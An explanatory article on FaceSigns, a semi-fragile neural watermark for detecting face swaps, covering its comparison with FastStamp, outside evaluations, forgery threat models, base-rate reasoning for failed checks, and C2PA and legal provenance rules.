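A camera that adds a watermark at capture needs a fast encoder. *FastStamp*, which Hussain, Neekhara, Koushanfar and others published in autumn 2022, used the same message loss in a much smaller network. Its encoder has about 45,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 528,000 for StegaStamp. It is smaller partly because it spreads the message over a 16 by 16 grid of numbers and then enlarges the grid. Spreading the message this way takes 32,768 adjustable numbers, while connecting every bit directly to every pixel position would take more than two million.

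On a reprogrammable chip, the encoder marked an image in 3 milliseconds, while StegaStamp took 205 milliseconds on a graphics processor. That is fast enough for video, but the chip drew an estimated 19 watts, far too much for a phone camera. The semi-fragile version kept 99.74% of the bits after mild JPEG compression and 51.11% after FaceSwap, the only forgery program in the test. It worked on smaller images, 128 by 128 pixels, and had a lower PSNR of 30.64.

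The FaceSigns preprint described FaceSigns as the first semi-fragile system based on deep learning that could certify the authenticity of digital media, "to the best of our knowledge", and the journal manuscript repeated the claim. One referee, apparently unaware that the same team had written both papers, called the claim inappropriate because *FastStamp* had already studied the subject. But the FaceSigns preprint came out months before *FastStamp*, which cites it as earlier work.

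*FastStamp* provides a better objection to the claim that FaceSigns was first. It lists FakeTagger, a neural watermarking system from 2021, among the earlier proposals for using semi-fragile watermarks against deepfakes. The claim therefore depends on whether FakeTagger belongs in that category.

The referee asked for a more accurate description of the contribution and a comparison with recent work, and recommended acceptance after the authors revised the manuscript. Another referee, reporting on the revised version, still said the paper's main contribution was being first. Referees had also asked how much the discriminator improved image quality and how the system would handle messages longer than 128 bits. In the last round, one of them noted that the authors had added important experiments and further comparisons with existing work, and considered the paper ready to publish.

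## What a FaceSigns watermark can and cannot prove

FaceSigns is useful only if a forger can't get a fake past the check. Neekhara and colleagues considered three ways a forger might do this and proposed defences against each, but reported testing only one.

### Three threats and the replies

A forger could keep making small changes to a fake and resubmitting it until the decoder reads a valid message. The team would therefore run the decoder on a secure server that returns only "authentic" or "manipulated", keep the valid messages secret, and change them often. Hiding the decoded bits takes away the forger's most useful feedback. But the preprint's claim that the remaining yes-or-no answers are unusable for an attack seems too strong, because researchers had already fooled face-recognition systems using only their final decisions. Limiting the number of queries would help, as it does with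 detectors.

Someone with the original and the marked version of a photograph could work out which pixel changes make up the watermark and add them to a fake. The encoder tailors those changes to each picture, so the team expected a copied mark to fail. When they copied marks from 100 pictures onto 100 others, the decoder recovered only 17.6% of the bits, or about 23 of 128.

A mark copied this way would fail the check, although reversing every decoded bit would recover 82.4% of the message. The decoder therefore seems to have flipped the bits in response to the mismatch, as it did after FaceSwap. The test covered only transfers to other pictures. The preprint has no result for copying the mark onto an altered version of the same photograph, which a forger might prefer because much more of the picture still matches.

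The third threat is an imitation encoder, which a forger could train on pairs of original and marked pictures. Neekhara and colleagues suggest that cameras store only the marked version, so that nobody can collect such pairs. They also suggest putting a time-stamp and a device code in each message. An imitation could learn to write a message that is the same in every training picture, but it has nothing fixed to learn if the message keeps changing. Both defences sound reasonable for a closed camera system, though the team didn't test them.

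### What encryption protects

Encryption stops a forger from composing a new valid message, but not from reusing an old one. The decoder outputs the encrypted bits, and the checker compares them with the ones it expects. A forger who got those bits from a genuine photograph and had a working encoder could put them into a fake without knowing what they mean. A real system would therefore have to keep its encoder and decoder private.

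Time-stamps and device codes make reuse riskier for the forger, because a fake with a copied message also carries the original photograph's time and camera, which may not match what the forger claims about the picture. The checker still needs a record of what each camera produced, because ordinary copies of a photograph also share the same message. A stronger defence would tie the message to the picture's content, for example by including a short summary of the face, but FaceSigns doesn't do this.

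Changing messages also make checking harder. After JPEG compression the decoder gets about two of the 128 bits wrong, and with a typical block cipher even one wrong bit turns the decrypted message into nonsense. The checker therefore can't simply decrypt the message and read the time, but has to find the closest match in a list of messages already issued, or use some of the 128 bits for error correction. Even with a billion messages on the list, a threshold of 110 matching bits keeps the chance that an unmarked picture would match any of them by luck below one in ten million.

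Secrecy also limits who can verify a picture. With symmetric encryption, which the preprint suggests, the same key encrypts and decrypts, so anyone with the key can create messages as well as check them. The public would have to send pictures to the operator's server and trust the answer. Digital signatures avoid this by using a private key to sign and a public key to check. But a common type of signature is 512 bits long, four times the length of a FaceSigns message.

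### Tests by other researchers

Four teams have compared FaceSigns with their own watermarks, so each had an interest in the outcome. *Social Media Authentication and Combating Deepfakes using Semi-fragile Invisible Image Watermarking* (Nadimpalli and Rattani, 2024) trained the competing systems on the same face collections. *FractalForensics* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used celebrity portraits and eight deepfake programs in its main test. *DeepForgeSeal* (Fernando, Fookes and Sridharan, 2025) ran the public FaceSigns code, also on portraits. *Whether, Which, and Whose* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, used group photographs. The table shows the average share of bits that FaceSigns recovered.

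| Test | Pictures | After JPEG | After added noise | After face manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neekhara and colleagues | Single faces | 98.38% | Not tested | 31.77–64.93% |
| Nadimpalli and Rattani | Single faces | 93.75–98.54% | Not tested | 38.32–45.58% (one face-swap program); 49.88–50.91% (averages for three GANs) |
| Wang and colleagues | Single faces | 96.68% | 52.08% | 49.95–51.79% |
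| Fernando and colleagues | Single faces | 87% | 73% | 49–62% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Group photographs | 50.17% | 52.52% | 59.37–65.33% |

All the teams found that manipulation breaks the watermark on single faces. This is the best-supported claim about FaceSigns because the outside tests included programs that its developers had not tried, including several for reenactment.

The results for harmless processing are less consistent. Fernando and colleagues found that 87% of the bits survived JPEG compression, or about 111 of 128. With a threshold of 110, a system with that average would reject many genuine pictures. Cropping left 72% of the bits, or about 92. In their tests, FaceSigns separated real from manipulated portraits with 80% to 96% accuracy, depending on the deepfake program and the picture collection.

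Noise is a clear weakness. FaceSigns was not trained on random noise, whereas *FractalForensics* was. In the test by Wang and colleagues, noise reduced FaceSigns to near-guessing on one collection and to 67% on another. They still report an average AUC of 0.989 for FaceSigns and attribute its good scores to a small gap between genuine and fake pictures. For noisy pictures, however, the averages for genuine and fake differ by less than two percentage points, too little for a usable threshold. Noise already in a photograph when the camera adds the watermark shouldn't matter much, but a film-grain filter applied afterwards might.

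The mark was also easier to see than the developers reported. Wang and colleagues measured a PSNR of 30.60 and Fernando and colleagues 32.03, compared with 36.08 in the preprint. The two lower figures correspond to typical changes of about six to eight brightness levels, compared with about four for the preprint's figure.

Rival systems' advantages are sometimes smaller than they look. Nadimpalli and Rattani's complete system recovered fewer bits than FaceSigns at all three JPEG settings. Their best results for ordinary processing came from a version trained without simulated tampering, which still recovered 62% to 67% of its message after a face swap. With the same face-swap program, their complete system recovered 37% to 44%, slightly less on average than FaceSigns, but both were far below any sensible threshold.

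Nadimpalli and Rattani also trained their system against a network designed to erase the message while changing each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range. They report high resistance to several removal attacks, with and without access to the watermarking networks. Fernando and colleagues tried two learned removal attacks on FaceSigns, and the decoder still recovered 87% and 88% of the bits, just above a threshold of 110 bits. Removing the mark can make a genuine photograph fail verification, which might help someone who wants to discredit the photograph, but it can't make a fake pass.

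### Small faces in group photographs

The worst results for FaceSigns come from Zhang and colleagues, who measured an average error of 32.67% after ordinary processing and 36.79% after face swaps. The two averages are only about five bits apart, so no error threshold could separate genuine pictures from fakes in these tests.

They used WIDERFace, a collection of pictures from events such as parties and sports matches, at 1,024 by 700 pixels. They excluded faces smaller than 20 by 20 pixels, but the average face was still about 62 by 62. FaceSigns marks faces at 256 by 256, so shrinking such a face back to its original size discards about 94% of the marked pixels.

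The likely cause of the failure is the combination of shrinking and further processing, because FaceSigns was trained on one alteration at a time. Shrinking alone doesn't seem to explain it, since the training included pictures shrunk by a factor of two to five, and going from 256 to 62 is a factor of about four. The error on these small faces was only 8.94% after a change in colour saturation and 13.99% after a change in hue, but it rose to 43.10% after blurring, 47.48% after added noise and 49.83% after JPEG compression. As a result, a genuine face that somebody had merely compressed scored worse than a swapped one.

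The developers got their far better result on group photographs in a test that did not process the images further. Both results can be right, but the later test is probably closer to what happens to group photographs on social media, since platforms compress them.

Zhang and colleagues' own watermark had an average error of 0.63% after ordinary processing and 40.67% after face swaps, but it hides only 15 bits in each face. If the system tolerates one wrong bit, an unmarked face has a 1 in 2,048 chance of passing by luck, far higher than with a 128-bit message. Most of the competing methods marked whole pictures at 256 by 256 pixels, so the methods were not all tested under the same conditions.

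### A valid mark on a face that computers reject

Rodriguez Chivata, Ghiani and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Valid Watermark Is Not a Valid Identity* that a portrait can keep a valid watermark even when it no longer works for automatic face recognition. They tested FaceSigns and a second watermark on 933 portraits from two collections, taken under conditions similar to those for ID photos. Small changes to the marked portraits made two recognition systems reject the person in over 92% of cases. The FaceSigns decoder still read more than 99.7% of the bits, and a human viewer would see the same person.

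The attackers had full access to the recognition systems but none to the watermarking networks. It is still unknown whether such altered portraits would also defeat an unfamiliar recognition system, so the 92% shouldn't be taken as a prediction for a real border check.

In this experiment, the issuer had marked the real portrait and the face still belonged to the same person, so the watermark wasn't forged. In a forgery, the decoder would accept a picture that the issuer had never marked. A valid watermark is evidence that the face hasn't been swapped since the portrait was marked. It doesn't show that every pixel is unchanged, because FaceSigns tolerates small changes by design. It also doesn't show that a computer will recognise the person, so a passport office would need to check both the watermark and the face match.

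### Valid, broken and absent marks

A valid mark means the decoder found an expected message. If the system works and its secrets are safe, somebody with an authorised encoder marked the picture, and nobody has replaced the face since. The picture can still mislead. A genuine photograph of a politician laughing at a wedding will still verify if the caption says it was taken at a funeral. A time-stamp in the message could expose a false date, but only if the checker shows it to the viewer. A camera that embeds the mark would also mark a fake photographed from a screen.

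A broken mark means the picture once had a valid message and has since lost it. A face swap can cause this, but so can noise, cropping or heavy compression. An absent mark means nobody marked the picture, which is true of nearly every photograph.

The decoder often can't distinguish a broken mark from an absent one. In the test by Wang and colleagues, manipulated pictures matched about half of the bits, as an unmarked picture would by chance. A checker would need further evidence that the picture once had a mark, such as a publisher's records. Some newer systems add a second, robust watermark that survives a face swap. If the robust mark is readable and the semi-fragile one isn't, the checker knows that the picture has lost its semi-fragile mark.

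Without such evidence, the meaning of a failed check depends on how many genuine pictures have marks. Let *m* be the share of pictures that are manipulated and *c* the share of genuine pictures with a working mark. If every manipulated picture fails the check, the probability that an unverified picture is manipulated is

*m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *c*))

If 100 of 10,000 pictures are manipulated and 10% of the 9,900 genuine ones have marks, 8,910 genuine pictures fail the check along with the 100 fakes. An unverified picture then has about a 1.1% chance of being fake, barely above the 1% rate among all the pictures. If 95% of the genuine pictures have marks, only 495 of them fail, and the chance rises to about 17%. If ordinary processing then breaks one mark in 20, it falls to about 9%. About 99% of genuine pictures would need intact marks before an unverified picture was as likely to be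 fake as genuine.

On a social network, where few pictures have marks, a missing mark would be little reason for suspicion. A news agency that checks only pictures from its own cameras could mark a much larger share of them, so a missing mark would be a good reason to call the photographer.

### Signed metadata and the law

The main industry approach to provenance uses signed metadata instead of a breakable watermark. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for Content Credentials, records attached to a file that list its origin and edits. A camera or program signs the record, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. Leica introduced a camera with this feature in 2023, and Google added it to its Pixel 10 phones in 2025.

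Signatures detect even tiny changes, but as Rodriguez Chivata and colleagues explain, a signature belongs to an exact sequence of bytes and doesn't survive re-encoding or resizing. Many platforms also strip metadata from uploads. Provenance systems can therefore add an invisible watermark containing an identifier that lets a checker look up the original record. This watermark has to survive as much as possible, so it can't be fragile like FaceSigns. A checker could use the robust watermark to find the record and the semi-fragile one as evidence of whether the face had changed.

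California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, covers both synthetic and genuine media. From 2 August 2026, it requires large AI providers to put hidden provenance information in the images, video and audio their systems generate. From January 2027, large online platforms must detect and display provenance data. Manufacturers of cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from January 2028 must let users embed information such as the device and the time of capture, and must switch this option on by default. Signed metadata could probably meet that duty without a watermark like FaceSigns.

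The European Union's AI Act requires AI providers to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable form but doesn't require camera makers to authenticate genuine photographs. As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the marking rule. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed more time for systems already on the market.

No camera, phone or platform appears to use FaceSigns. Its developers have released a demonstration program and a trained model, which Rodriguez Chivata and colleagues used in their experiment. The chip design in *FastStamp* came closest to a product but remained a research prototype.
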